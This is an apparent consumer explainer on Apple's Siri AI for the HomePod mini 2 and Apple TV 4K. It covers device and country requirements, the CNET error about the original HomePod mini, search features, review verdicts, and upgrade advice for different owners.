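Apple confirms in general terms that the phone is involved. It says that the speaker works with a person's iPhone when they ask to hear a text or a note, and that the iPhone handles the request itself so that Apple does not learn the contents. The index search and the possible use of a server are inferences from how Siri AI works on the iPhone.

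Apple words that privacy promise almost identically on its Irish page for the HomePod mini 2, where it offers only classic Siri. The wording therefore describes an arrangement that predates Siri AI, and Apple may not have revised it for an assistant that uses server models for some of its work. If a server writes the answer about Mom, the phone has not completed the request on its own, even if Apple keeps its promise not to see or store the message. People who want to keep family messages off servers altogether cannot rely on this promise.

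### Who in the household can use it

Users control Siri AI on the speaker through the Home app, which also manages lights and other connected devices. Schock (2026) reports in *Siri-Update* that a switch for the Siri AI beta appears in the app after the test software is installed.

One person is the home's owner in that app and can invite the others. According to MacRumors' guide, the owner must have a device that supports Apple Intelligence before anyone can activate Siri AI. After that, people without such a device can get better music recommendations and answers that draw on world knowledge. Apple has a similar rule for its AI descriptions of security-camera recordings, which require the home's owner to have a suitable iPhone or iPad and a paid iCloud+ plan.

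The speaker can recognise up to six people by voice. This matters more for personal context than for music, because without it anyone nearby could ask what was in the owner's messages. Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* describes the setup for classic Siri, in which each person uses an iPhone or iPad to turn on Recognize My Voice and then Personal Requests. Their phone shows a notification whenever the speaker carries out one of those requests, so they would at least find out if it had mistaken someone else's voice for theirs. Some of the menus may change with Siri AI.

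For example, one person in a US couple might have an iPhone 15 Pro and be the owner in the Home app, while the other has an iPhone 13, which does not support Apple Intelligence.

Once the owner has installed the right software and turned Siri AI on, the owner or the partner can ask what there is to do nearby and then follow up about parking. Both should get better music suggestions. When the owner asks what time Mom is coming, Siri AI can look for the answer on the owner's iPhone 15 Pro. The partner can't get the same help with a question about their own mother, because their iPhone 13 can't supply personal context to Siri AI. The partner could already send a text through the speaker with classic Siri, but it is unclear from the rules MacRumors gives whether that still works after the owner switches the home to Siri AI.

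If the partner set up the home, neither of them gets Siri AI on the speaker, even with an iPhone 15 Pro in the house. Replacing the partner's iPhone 13 would fix this, and so would the partner having an iPad with an M1 chip or later. According to Engadget's *Only these iPhone models are getting the new Siri AI this fall*, a quick way to check a phone is to look in Settings for a section called Apple Intelligence & Siri.

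Apple does not say on the speaker's page whether the partner's questions count towards the owner's daily limit, which could matter in a house where children ask the speaker questions all day.

### Can a Mac take the phone's place?

MacRumors' guide contradicts itself on whether a Mac is enough for personal context on the HomePod mini 2. It first says that personal context comes through "a connected iPhone, iPad, or Mac", but later says that it requires an iPhone or iPad.

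The condition on Apple's product page, "Once set up with your iPhone or iPad", does not mention a Mac. AppleInsider and Schock also name only the iPhone and iPad in their reports on the beta, as did MacRumors in November. So the speaker probably will not get Siri AI if its owner's only Apple Intelligence device is a Mac.

A Mac might still help after an iPhone has done the setup, for example by supplying a message while the phone is off. The only evidence is one line in a guide that says something different elsewhere, so I would not treat this as a feature of the speaker.

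### What the Apple TV needs

The older Apple TVs have the same basic problem as the speaker. eWeek noted before the launch that the A15 chip in the 2022 model was below what Apple Intelligence requires, and the 2021 model is older still. Apple again relied on another device. *Buying A $299 Apple TV 4K For Siri AI?* (Velasco, 2026) quotes Apple's support page as requiring a "Siri AI-enabled, paired device nearby".

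"Nearby" suggests that the Apple TV needs the other device while someone is using Siri AI, as well as during setup. If so, children at home may be unable to use Siri AI on the television when their parents take the only suitable iPhone out. Apple's wording does not show whether this applies to every request or only to those that use personal context.

It is less clear whether the fourth-generation box needs a paired device. Its A19 chip is newer than the A17 Pro, the oldest iPhone chip that supports Apple Intelligence, so the processor should be able to run Apple's on-device models. But the box also needs enough memory, and Apple may require a paired device even if the hardware is capable. According to Velasco, the support page makes no exception for the new model, so the pairing requirement, read literally, applies to it too.

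The new box needs a suitable iPhone for personal context, as Apple said when it announced the product. A general question about an actor could in principle go from the box to Apple's servers without a phone. But spending $299 on the assumption that Siri AI will work in a home without a recent iPhone or iPad would be unwise.

The Apple TV can also recognize different users' voices. According to Apple's instructions for classic Siri, up to six people can set this up through an iPhone or iPad.

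### Languages and countries

Siri AI on the speaker will launch only in English, in the eight countries Apple named in October. Apple Intelligence supports 16 languages on the iPhone, so a phone can qualify in a language that Siri AI on the speaker does not yet support. Apple also requires the phone's language and its Siri language to match, so an owner who keeps an iPhone in Spanish would probably have to change it to English to use Siri AI on the speaker.

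Speaking English is not enough either. Ireland is not one of the eight countries, and on 21 November Apple's Irish page for the HomePod mini 2 described classic Siri where the US page has Siri AI. Apple does advertise Siri AI on its New Zealand page.

Ireland is in the European Union, where Apple limits Siri AI by device. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026) reported in June that EU users would get it on the Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro, but not at first on the iPhone or iPad. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open some of their functions to competitors.

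The pattern does fit the law's coverage. The European Commission, which enforces the act, brought the iPhone's operating system under it in 2023 and the iPad's in 2024, but not the Mac's. The act therefore probably influenced Apple's decision, but this doesn't show that it forbids Siri AI. Apple gave the same reason for holding back Apple Intelligence in 2024. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, responded that Apple was in effect admitting that the features would harm competition.

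The speaker needs an iPhone or iPad with Siri AI turned on, so it cannot have the assistant where Apple withholds Siri AI from both. The older Apple TVs probably have the same problem. Whether a Mac would be enough matters most in these places, because a Mac in Dublin can have Siri AI. If it were enough, Apple could offer Siri AI on the speaker there, but so far it has not.

European law explains only some of the gaps. Apple also describes classic Siri on its Malaysian page for the speaker, and Malaysia is neither in the EU nor among the eight countries. Apple Intelligence does not work on supported devices bought in mainland China, where Apple is still working through regulatory requirements. It also does not work on devices bought elsewhere if the user is in mainland China and has an Apple Account registered there.

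### Did the hardware delay the speaker?

The HomePod mini 2's 2GB of memory does not by itself explain why Siri AI came late to the speaker. In November, testers got the assistant on the same speakers that Apple had sold without it in October. Apple had listed a watch with the same chip and memory as compatible since June, and it brought Siri AI to Apple TVs with chips too old for Apple Intelligence before bringing it to the speaker.

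The hardware may have contributed indirectly to the delay. Because the speaker depends on a phone for personal context, Apple had to get software on two devices working together, and testers needed new versions of both. The watch also had to wait for a later beta, while developers could try Siri AI immediately in June on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. But needing a phone cannot be the whole explanation, because the older Apple TVs also depend on a nearby device, and their owners had the finished software more than two weeks before the speaker's first beta.

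Apple mentions the delay without explaining it, and on 5 December it was still promising only "a future software update" on its US product page.

Reports from before the launch blamed software for the speaker's delay. Gurman reported that the hardware was finished, and 9to5Mac's *tvOS 27 beta code references Siri AI for HomePod, Apple TV* reported that the new devices had been due in the fall of 2025 until delays to Siri AI pushed them back. Those reports concern the wait for the speaker itself and came out before anyone knew that Apple would sell it without the assistant. Unfinished software is still the most likely reason for the assistant's further delay, since testers needed only a software update to get it.

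Apple may have decided against delaying the speaker further because waiting for the finished 27.3 software would have meant missing Black Friday and part of the Christmas season. Apple promised on its Irish page that, starting on Black Friday, anyone who bought a HomePod mini 2 would get a €20 gift card.

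## Why was it reported that the original HomePod mini would get Siri AI?

The report was a mistake by CNET, a technology news site. On 14 October, the day after Apple's announcement, CNET's Jeff Carlson wrote that the 2020 HomePod mini would get Siri AI later in the year. MacRumors repeated the claim. About an hour later, 9to5Mac published a denial from Apple, and CNET corrected its article.

Apple had started taking orders for the HomePod mini 2 the day before the report. Someone who owned an original HomePod mini could reasonably have cancelled an order after reading that the old speaker would get the same assistant for free.

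### The report and the correction

Carlson compared the chips in the two speakers. The new speaker had a faster chip, the S10, which "should help with processing Siri AI requests". But Carlson wrote that "the current S5-powered HomePod Mini" would also get Siri AI before the end of the year, "along with updates to iOS 27.2".

MacRumors' *HomePod Mini 1 Will Also Support Siri AI Later This Year* (2026) quoted both sentences at 12:36 p.m. Eastern time. The full headline ended with "Says CNET", so MacRumors was open about its source, though anyone skimming the headline would have read the claim before the attribution. The story began by saying that Siri AI would "apparently" not be limited to the new speaker.

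The denial came at 1:30 p.m., 54 minutes after MacRumors' story. *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that CNET had corrected its article and Apple had sent 9to5Mac a statement. Of the two HomePod minis, only the second would get Siri AI.

Apple's statement may have arrived slightly later than that. 9to5Mac edited its article at 1:48 p.m., and the article's web address starts with "no" where the headline now has "Apple confirms". This suggests the site first published its own denial and added Apple's statement later. Even so, Apple had settled the question within about 70 minutes of MacRumors' story.

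Christoffel had thought the claim unlikely because Apple had given no evidence for it. That was a sensible reason for doubt, but Apple had also given no evidence that the older Apple TVs would get Siri AI until it promised that they would.

Apple's list of Siri AI requirements would not have settled the matter either. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is coming to Apple TV 4K, including models from 2021* (2026) did not report until 13 November that Apple had updated the list to cover older Apple TVs. On 14 October, the list apparently still omitted devices to which Apple had just promised the assistant, so a reader who did not find the original HomePod mini there could not have concluded much.

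AppleInsider's *No, Siri AI is not coming to the first-generation HomePod mini* (2026) reported the same day that the site had confirmed the exclusion for itself. Its summary mistakenly calls the excluded device the "first generation HomePod with the S5 chip". The first-generation HomePod is a larger speaker from 2018 with a different chip, and the headline shows that AppleInsider meant the mini. Hardy (2026) reported the exclusion for Cult of Mac in *Original HomePod mini won't get Siri AI* at 3:30 p.m., about three hours after MacRumors' story.

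Nothing since has cast doubt on the correction. When Apple added Siri AI to its speaker software in the 30 November beta, reports described it only on the HomePod mini 2.

### Where the mistake may have come from

It is unclear how Carlson came to make the claim, but the most useful clue is the version number. A HomePod does not run iOS, and Apple had not said which software version would bring Siri AI to the HomePod mini 2. It had, however, given a version for the older Apple TVs, tvOS 27.2.

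The CNET article's web address also refers to Siri AI coming to "older Apple devices", so Carlson was probably writing about the Apple TV as well. Carlson may have thought that a promise about older Apple TVs included the original HomePod mini. But this is a guess from two small details, and somebody at Apple may have given CNET wrong information.

The Apple TV news had been prominent. MacRumors published *Older Apple TV 4K Models to Gain Apple Intelligence* (2026) on the morning of 13 October, and Engadget reported the same news five minutes later in Bonk's *Some older Apple TV models are also getting Siri AI* (2026).

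It also made the claim about the speaker more believable. Adorno (2026), in *Your Apple TV 4K Just Got An Unexpected Big Upgrade*, explained that the older boxes could offer personal context because an iPhone would do part of the work. A reader might well have wondered why a 2020 speaker could not use the phone in the same way, since the HomePod mini 2 does.

Adorno seems to have got a detail wrong too. The article said owners of older boxes could try Siri AI by installing the tvOS 27.2 beta, but the leaker pdfu later said that only Apple's internal builds had enabled it until November. Apple had announced several devices at once, with different dates and conditions for the same assistant, and CNET was evidently not the only outlet to confuse them.

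The delay to the new speaker, which Christoffel had reported on 13 October, may have added to the confusion. It meant that a HomePod mini would get the assistant in a later update, but it was the new one, which nobody owned yet. Carlson can't simply have mistaken one speaker for the other, though, because the article contrasted their chips by name.

### The September leak

People who follow Apple news had also seen Siri AI linked to the HomePod mini three weeks earlier, when pdfu posted evidence from the code of HomePod Software 27 on 23 September. *Here’s what Siri AI looks like on HomePod mini, per leak* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that the code included support for Siri AI and a new design for the status lights, the coloured glow on top of the speaker that shows when Siri is active.

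At the time, Apple had sold only one speaker called the HomePod mini, so owners who saw that headline had good reason to think it was about the speaker they already had.

In the article itself, however, Christoffel expected Siri AI to reach the HomePod "via new hardware", and noted that many people had drawn the same conclusion in June. The summary of AppleInsider's *Siri AI upgrade is a dead cert for a HomePod mini update* (2026) also warned that the assistant might not come to speakers already in people's homes. But "HomePod mini update" in the headline could mean either a new model or new software for the old one.

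The leaked code could not show which model Apple had in mind. Apple's old and new speakers run the same operating system, so code written for an unreleased speaker can be present but unused on an old one. Conversely, Chawake took traces of Siri AI in a test version of tvOS as a hint about a new Apple TV, but Apple eventually brought the assistant to two older models too.

There is no evidence that Carlson relied on the leak, and the leak does not explain the reference to version 27.2, but it may have made the claim sound familiar to readers.

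### Which older devices get Siri AI?

Among Apple's older speakers and television boxes, only two models get it.

| Device | Released | Siri AI? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple TV 4K, third generation | 2022 | Yes | On Apple's list of supported devices |
| Apple TV 4K, second generation | 2021 | Yes | On Apple's list of supported devices |
| Apple TV 4K, first generation | 2017 | No | Not on the list, and cannot run tvOS 27 |
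| Original HomePod mini | 2020 | No | Apple ruled it out on 14 October |
| HomePod, second generation (the large speaker) | 2023 | No | Not available in the beta that brought Siri AI to the HomePod mini 2 |

The two supported boxes have been able to run Siri AI since tvOS 27.2.1. Their owners get most of what the new box offers, although according to Apple's instructions for using Siri, only the fourth generation supports hands-free listening. Adorno also lists some Apple Intelligence features that Apple left off the Apple TV altogether, such as making pictures and rewriting text.

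Tom's Guide's *tvOS 27 cuts off two Apple TV devices* reported in June that the new operating system would not run on the 2017 Apple TV 4K or the 2015 Apple TV HD. Since Siri AI arrived in an update to tvOS 27, neither box can install it. Apple has called all four generations "Apple TV 4K", so owners of the first may read that Siri AI has come to the Apple TV 4K and look for a setting that isn't there. The Settings app shows the exact model under General > About.

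The large HomePod costs more than twice as much as the HomePod mini 2, but its S7 chip comes from a 2021 watch and is three generations older than the S10. iTouch.hu's *iOS 27.3 újítások* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a 9to5Mac story, reported on 1 December that the speaker did not have Siri AI in the new beta. Its suggestion that owners might have to wait for a HomePod 3 is speculation.

The large HomePod's exclusion is a little less certain than that of the original HomePod mini. Apple answered a direct question about the original mini, but the main evidence for the large HomePod is a test version of the software, and Apple could still add Siri AI in a later one. Apple hasn't promised to do so, however, and it would be unwise to buy a large HomePod in the hope of getting it.

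### Why not the original HomePod mini?

In June, before Apple had announced any of the new devices, Cult of Mac cited privacy as the reason Apple's older speakers might not get Siri AI, even though Amazon's equally basic ones could run an AI assistant. Amazon sends every Alexa+ request to a data centre, so the speaker needs very little computing power. Apple prefers to process requests on the device where it can. Cult of Mac accepted that Apple could in theory run Siri AI for old speakers entirely on its own secure servers, but thought this very unlikely.

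The prediction about existing speakers was right, but the explanation looks weaker now that Apple has brought Siri AI to devices that rely on a nearby iPhone. The 2021 Apple TV even uses a chip from the 2018 iPhones, which is older than the one in the original HomePod mini.

But a 2018 phone chip is much more powerful than a 2019 watch chip, and the speaker also has less memory. Its S5 chip may not have enough capacity left for the new assistant while recognising voices, playing music and exchanging requests with a phone. Apple also has a commercial reason to keep Siri AI for the new speaker. If the original got it too, owners would have much less reason to replace a device that sounds fine and looks nearly the same. But Apple had the same motive with the Apple TV and still gave the older boxes Siri AI, so a hardware limit is the more likely explanation.

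### What owners of the older speakers keep

As Hardy pointed out, owners keep classic Siri, including the timers, music requests and messages they already use. The speakers also still work as smart-home hubs and with AirPlay, Apple's system for playing sound from a phone or computer over the home network.

Apple is also still adding features to them. Cult of Mac gave the example of AutoMix, which HomePod Software 27 brings to the speakers. It uses AI to blend the end of one Apple Music song into the start of the next, as a DJ would.

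Apple also lets owners of the large second-generation HomePod use it in the new four-speaker surround system.

iTouch.hu reported that in the third beta of iOS 27.3, classic Siri starts suggesting a switch to Siri AI when it can't handle a request and the user's device supports Siri AI. Owners of an original HomePod mini could switch on a recent iPhone, but the speaker would keep using classic Siri.

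For now, owners of the original HomePod mini are missing less than the advertising implies, because the HomePod mini 2 also has classic Siri unless its owner installs test software. In the eight launch countries, those who also have a 2021 or 2022 Apple TV and a suitable iPhone can already use Siri AI by speaking into the Apple TV remote, without buying anything.

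## What does Siri AI add when you look for something to watch or hear?

On the Apple TV, Siri AI lets people ask about the programme they are watching, search for shows in ordinary sentences and find one a friend recommended. Apple says this is "transforming" how people search, though the Apple TV has had voice search since 2015 and could already do more with it than many people remember. Of the reviewers who tried Siri AI on the new box in November, one called its hands-free control broadly useful, while two thought Siri AI was poor at helping them choose something to watch.

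### What classic Siri could already do

When Apple first put Siri on the Apple TV, MacRumors' *Apple Announces New Apple TV With Siri, App Store, New User Interface* (2015) gave "Show me New Girl" and "Find the best funny movies from the '80s" as sample requests. Viewers who missed a line could ask "What did she say?", and the Apple TV would rewind 15 seconds and briefly show subtitles.

The technology columnist Walt Mossberg tried several Siri searches on the 2015 Apple TV that October, in a review reposted as techyes' *Apple tv 2015 walt mossberg review* (2015). Asking for "Season four of The West Wing" brought up the right season from both iTunes and Netflix, with the episodes and the cast. Mossberg could also find *When Harry Met Sally* without its title, by asking for films with Billy Crystal and Meg Ryan. Siri also accepted follow-ups, so when a request for mystery films returned a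 very long list, Mossberg could add "only the good ones".

Like Mossberg, Nilay Patel of The Verge approved, saying that Siri worked "reasonably well", as quoted in Fortune's roundup of the first reviews (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015).

By 2025 Apple was advertising that Siri could recognise who was speaking and answer "What should I watch?" with suggestions based on what that person had watched.

A fairly simple system can handle most of these requests by turning them into filters. "The best funny movies from the '80s" becomes a genre, a decade and a minimum rating, and "only the good ones" raises the minimum. A language model should help when a request depends on something the catalogue doesn't label, because filters can't handle it.

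### Calling the assistant

Only the fourth-generation Apple TV 4K can hear people without the remote, and its microphones seem to work well if the box is in the open. Jewiss (2026), in BGR's *Apple TV 4K (2026) Review*, kept it in an open TV stand and could talk to it from the sofa. During setup, the owner says a few phrases to Siri to check that the microphones pick them up. Jewiss warned that the microphones might not work as well in a closed cabinet, so people who hide their electronics may lose hands-free control. TechRadar lists the microphones among the box's drawbacks because some people will not want them in the living room.

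Hands-free control and Siri AI are separate features, although Apple introduced both on the 2026 Apple TV 4K. Apple also advertises hands-free use on its Irish product page, where it calls the assistant "Siri", so the microphones evidently work with classic Siri. A new Apple TV in Dublin can therefore respond to "Hey Siri" without having Siri AI. Someone in Chicago can use Siri AI on a 2021 model, but needs the remote to do so. The microphones are exclusive to the 2026 model, although Jewiss calls four-speaker sound its only exclusive feature.

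Owners of older Apple TV boxes have a partial substitute. Apple's tvOS 27 user guide has a section on controlling the Apple TV with Siri on other devices, so someone with a HomePod in the room may not need the remote. But the HomePod would receive the request, and an original HomePod mini has only classic Siri. It would probably handle "play *Severance* on the TV" but have trouble with vaguer requests.

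The hands-free command "Hey Siri, find the remote" makes a lost remote play a sound, which is useful even to people who never search by voice.

### From a question to a film

Siri AI shows search results across the whole screen. One of Apple's pictures shows thumbnails for *Prehistoric Planet*, *The Elephant Queen* and *Earthsounds* below a line of text introducing "some nature documentaries available on Apple TV". It looks good, but classic Siri could search by genre too.

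A better example in Apple's announcement is "What Apple TV shows won at the Emmy Awards this year?" The assistant has to look up the winners and match them to programmes the viewer can watch. Apple says the results appear as poster art from the Apple TV app, with follow-up suggestions such as "More award-winning comedies".

The viewer can choose a suggestion or ask another question. The Apple TV could already handle some follow-ups, as Mossberg's example of mystery films shows, but Siri AI should allow a wider range of them. After seeing the Emmy winners, for example, a viewer might ask which one has the shortest episodes or which is the least grim.

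Requests based on mood are harder still, and the best published examples come from Netflix, which has tested its own AI voice search. 9to5Mac presented it as a sign of what Apple Intelligence might do for the Apple TV, and quoted the journalist Janko Roettgers, who had early access and called it "remarkable". Roettgers asked for "date night movies from the '80s" and got *The Breakfast Club*. Classic Siri could take a similar request for funny '80s films in 2015, but "date night" is not a genre. Roettgers also told Netflix's search "I like the music of Brian Eno" and asked what to watch. It suggested *Abstract*, a documentary series about design, which a search by genre and cast would be unlikely to suggest.

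Roettgers's results show that this kind of search can work on a television. They are not evidence that Siri AI does it equally well.

Siri AI also answers questions during a programme, in a small overlay that leaves most of the picture visible. Apple's examples are "Where was *Pluribus* filmed?" and "Is this appropriate for a 15-year-old?" A web search should easily answer the first. For the second, Siri AI has to identify what is playing and then make a judgement that the official age rating only partly covers. A parent would be wise to check the rating as well, because a wrong answer might do harm.

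"Play the show Alinda recommended" is the request with the least precedent in classic Siri. It uses personal context, so it needs an iPhone with Apple Intelligence. If the recommendation was in a text, the assistant has to find the message, identify the title, find a service that carries the show and start it. This can fail at several steps, for instance if Alinda recommended two shows, or one that shares its name with a film. If Alinda mentioned the show only in person, the phone probably has no record of it.

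### Which services, and whose taste?

Apple's examples are confusing because "Apple TV" is a box, an app and a streaming service. The Emmy question is about programmes on the service. *Pluribus* and the three nature documentaries are also Apple's own titles.

Apple therefore chose fairly easy demonstrations. It has the artwork, descriptions and episode lists for its own programmes, and it can be sure that its own app will open them. Most people subscribe to several services, and a request whose best answer is on another company's service is a harder test.

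Siri AI very likely searches several outside services, because classic Siri already searched iTunes, Netflix, Hulu, HBO and Showtime in 2015, and it would be strange for Apple to release a new assistant with a narrower search. Apple's Irish page lists Disney+, Prime Video, Netflix, HBO Max and ESPN among the services available on the Apple TV 4K, but doesn't establish that Siri AI searches all of their catalogues. Apple's examples don't show how Siri AI ranks outside services' programmes against Apple's own.

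Someone who asks Siri AI to play a show may still need the remote to choose a profile in the streaming app. Apple TV user profiles are meant to carry over into these apps, but AppleInsider's *tvOS 26 review* found in September 2025 that none of the major services supported them. People had to pick a profile each time they opened Netflix, Hulu, Peacock or HBO. The services may have changed this since.

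Recommendations are also harder on a shared television. AppleInsider's reviewer never used the profiles and complained that the watchlist was full of *Bluey* and Mickey Mouse. An assistant that relied on that list would suggest more cartoons to an adult. Voice recognition could help by telling the parent from the child, but everyone in the household has to set it up first.

Classic Siri already used viewing history, and Siri AI presumably still does. But Apple emphasised in its announcement the information the assistant can get from the viewer's iPhone.

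### What reviewers found

TechRadar's reviewer, Matt Bolton, described Siri AI as "inconsistent and not smart enough even at its best". Apple may well fix the inconsistency, since Siri AI is still in beta. The second criticism is more serious, because it means Siri AI disappointed him even when it worked properly.

Mike Prospero reached a similar conclusion for Tom's Guide, under the heading "Siri: Still a work in progress". Prospero wrote that the new Siri should "in theory" make it easier to find something to watch, but listed its weakness at this among the reasons not to buy the box.

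What Hi-Fi? was more favorable. In *Why new Apple TV 4K is worth its hefty price*, Hardy (2026) counted a smarter Siri as one of the improvements.

These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. What Hi-Fi? praised operating the box by voice, which includes simple tasks such as starting a programme without finding the remote. The two critical reviews were about intelligence and discovery. An assistant can handle "pause" and "play the next episode" well but offer little to somebody who doesn't know what to watch. Hardy's praise is also consistent with this, because Siri AI can be smarter than classic Siri but still not smart enough for Bolton.

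Future publishes TechRadar, Tom's Guide and What Hi-Fi?, but different people reviewed the assistant for each, and they clearly did not coordinate their opinions. All three judged the assistant as it was at launch.

### Is Apple TV search still bad?

On the day Apple announced the new box, the developer Michael Tsai complained that search on the Apple TV "has always been bad and is still bad". He was describing the old search, since Siri AI didn't reach the Apple TV until a month later. His claim that search was always bad is also harsher than what Mossberg and Patel wrote in 2015, though they were reviewing a new product and he had used an Apple TV for years.

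Besides criticising the search, Tsai felt that Apple hid the programmes people were in the middle of watching and promoted what it wanted them to watch. Tsai wanted a plain list, like the column browser in the old iTunes. A reader named John Cooper agreed about the search and the obscured content, but called the Apple TV the most reliable device in the house. Cooper's household had yet to be convinced to use Siri "for anything more complex than setting a timer".

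Siri AI could help with some of this, because people who can say what they want don't have to go through rows of promoted shows to reach it. But a full-screen page of posters with further suggestions is very different from a plain list, and if the suggestions favour Apple's own programmes, Tsai will have the same complaint about the new screen. The November reviews don't suggest that Apple has solved the problem. For people like Cooper, who rarely use Siri, a better voice assistant will make little difference unless Apple also improves the ordinary menus and typed search.

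### Google and Amazon

Google offers its Gemini assistant on televisions and streaming boxes that run Google TV, and Amazon offers Alexa+ on its Fire TV devices. Tom's Guide preferred both to Siri AI, but this is one reviewer's overall judgement, and other testers might disagree. That preference fits with Bolton's view that Siri AI is not smart enough.

The streaming box with the best assistant may not be the best box overall. What Hi-Fi? found the Google TV Streamer and Amazon's Fire TV Cube disappointing, and called the new Apple TV 4K the best video streamer on sale. People who usually know what they want to watch will care more about picture and sound than about which company gives the best suggestions.

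The streaming services also compete with Siri AI. If Netflix releases its voice search widely, its subscribers may get better suggestions inside the Netflix app than from Siri AI, because Netflix knows its own catalogue and what each profile has watched. Siri AI's advantage would be searching several services at once, for people who don't mind which one a film comes from.

### Music on the HomePod mini 2

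If Siri AI can do the same things on the HomePod mini 2 as on the Apple TV, people should be able to describe the music they want and then refine the request. For example, they could ask for something to cook to, then for something with fewer vocals.

There is little evidence yet of how well Siri AI helps people find something to watch or hear. The day after the first beta, Pandey (2026) wrote in *HomePod mini 2’s biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta* that owners could try "smarter conversations and personal requests". Better conversation should help with follow-ups about music, but it doesn't show that the assistant makes good recommendations.

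Choosing music without a screen is also harder in one respect. On a television, Siri AI can show several posters, and the viewer can ignore the bad ones. On a speaker, it has to play one choice or read out a list, which quickly gets tedious. A poor guess is therefore more noticeable, although the listener can recognize it within seconds and ask for something else, while recognizing a poor choice of film might take half an hour.

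People who own both products may not have to wait for the speaker's update. The Apple TV can also play music on request and use HomePods as its speakers. In countries where Siri AI is available, owners could ask the Apple TV for music and hear it through a HomePod mini 2 that still has classic Siri. Using the button on the remote would be safer than saying "Hey Siri", because the speaker might answer instead.

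## Was it worth buying the devices for Siri AI?

Most reviewers said the devices were not worth buying for Siri AI alone. They generally liked both products, but mainly as a speaker and a streaming box. Reviewers of the HomePod mini 2 could not judge Siri AI on that device because Apple had not released the assistant.

### The speaker, without its assistant

The most positive review, Hardy's (2026) *HomePod mini 2 offers a big step up from the original*, appeared in Cult of Mac on 2 November, three days after the speaker went on sale. Hardy wrote that the speaker had richer bass and ran faster, and called it a worthwhile upgrade. AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026), published the same day, found some promise in the speaker but "just not enough here yet".

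In Engadget's 19 November review, *Apple HomePod mini 2 review*, Steele (2026) called the speaker a necessary but underwhelming update whose main improvement was a chip meant for an assistant Apple was still working on. Engadget scored it 7.2 out of 10, according to Stinson (2026), in *The Big Problem With Apple's HomePod Mini 2 Isn't Siri*. Engadget liked the clean sound and simple setup, but marked the speaker down for unreliable output and a lack of major upgrades, as well as the missing assistant.

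Stinson, writing for BGR, thought the price bothered people more than the wait for Siri AI. The evidence for that is thin. It consists of other outlets' reviews and a Reddit user who could live without "the Siri stuff" and recommended the original as better value. But the Reddit user has a point, because many people use a small speaker for music and timers, which classic Siri already handles.

BGR's review is the most useful for people deciding whether to upgrade. In *HomePod Mini 2 Review*, Jewiss (2026) spent a few weeks with the new model in place of the two original HomePod minis used in the kitchen and bedroom since 2020. Jewiss called it an excellent device that a software update was holding back, and a better buy for newcomers than for people who already own a HomePod. The faster Wi-Fi and compatibility with more of Apple's other devices proved more useful than the Sound Glow lights.

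Jewiss and Hardy disagree about the sound. Jewiss warned that anyone upgrading for better audio would be disappointed, because the parts that make the sound haven't changed since 2020. Hardy could still be right, since the new chip's processing could get more bass out of the same parts. But Jewiss had lived with both models in the same rooms and would probably have noticed a large difference. Anyone who wants the new speaker for its bass should try to hear one first.

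All of these judgements are of a speaker with classic Siri. BGR's summary also predicts that the HomePod mini 2 will be "much more compelling when Siri AI finally arrives". That may well be true, but Jewiss had no finished assistant to test. The closest evidence is from the Apple TV, where reviewers had Siri AI and two of them found it poor at suggesting something to watch. It might do better on a speaker, where people will ask it about other things, or worse without a screen.

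### The Apple TV, with its assistant

Reviewers of the fourth-generation Apple TV 4K mostly agreed that it was the best streaming box on sale and that it cost too much. AppleInsider called the price "eye-watering" and hard to justify. Steele (2026), in *Apple TV 4K (4th gen) review*, considered it the best premium box but harder to recommend than before. TechRadar's Matt Bolton, who had "wholeheartedly" recommended the 2022 model, found very little meaningful improvement in the new one, which costs twice as much.

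What Hi-Fi? made the best case for the hardware. Its reviewers found the picture slightly better than the previous model's, particularly with lower-resolution programmes, and the sound cleaner and punchier. They still doubted that upgrading was worthwhile for people who cared only about picture and sound. Hardy was the most willing to defend the price, citing speed, sound and a smarter Siri.

A reviewer can call the Apple TV the best box available and still advise against buying it. Someone with no streaming box may reasonably pay more for it than for the cheaper products from Google and Amazon, but someone who owns the 2022 model already has most of what the reviewers praised. Jewiss reached roughly that conclusion after replacing a 2022 box with the new one, finding it still the best but no longer an easy recommendation for everyone.

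Some of the harshest opinions came from people who had not used the device. The day after the announcement, Tsai quoted Maynard Handley, an Apple customer and employee since 1990, who saw nothing compelling in it for existing owners. Joe Rosensteel suggested asking what an owner would be getting from the box a year or two later, which is a good test.

Apple can keep improving Siri AI, which should help the new box pass that test. But owners of older boxes have Siri AI too, and will get the same improvements unless Apple starts reserving them for the newest model.

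### An owner of the original HomePod mini

For this person, Siri AI is a reason to upgrade eventually, because Apple has ruled it out on the old speaker. It was not a good reason to upgrade in November, because the new $149 speaker still had the same assistant as the old one.

Buyers also gain less than the advertising suggests. The speaker can use Siri AI only if its owner has an iPhone or iPad with Siri AI, so the owner can already have the same kind of conversation on that device. The speaker mainly saves them from fetching it and lets other people in the room join in. This is useful in a kitchen, where people's hands are often wet, but it is a much smaller gain than getting a new assistant for the first time.

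It makes sense to try Siri AI on the phone for a few weeks, then wait for reviews of the finished speaker software. If the phone version is useful mostly at a desk, the speaker won't change much. Waiting has little downside because the original speaker still works as before.

The answer is different for someone who wants four-speaker surround sound, which the original doesn't support, or who wants to use the speaker with a Mac, because those features work now. People with a stereo pair would need to replace both speakers, which would cost $298.

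### An owner of a third-generation Apple TV 4K

This owner should not buy the new box for Siri AI, because the old one can run it for free if they have a suitable iPhone or iPad nearby. They can turn it on in the settings and find out whether they use it.

If they do, they may start to want the microphones on the 2026 model. Hands-free control could matter a lot to someone who finds a remote hard to hold. Anyone who just keeps losing the remote can buy the new Siri Remote on its own, since it works with every Apple TV, as Jewiss pointed out.

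The remaining improvements are a faster chip, slightly better picture and sound, and support for four HomePods. The surround sound was one of Jewiss's favourite additions, but Jewiss doubted many people would benefit, given the price of the speakers. Owners who already have four suitable HomePods, or were about to buy them, have a decent reason to upgrade, but most others don't need to spend the $299.

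Owners of the second-generation box from 2021 are in nearly the same position, although they may notice the extra speed more because their box is older.

### A household without a compatible iPhone or iPad

These buyers should treat the HomePod mini 2 as a speaker with classic Siri, no matter how soon Apple releases the update. If their iPhone is too old for Apple Intelligence, they can still use the speaker for music, timers and smart-home controls. If they have only Android phones, they probably can't set it up. Jewiss did that by holding an iPhone next to the speaker and following the instructions on the phone.

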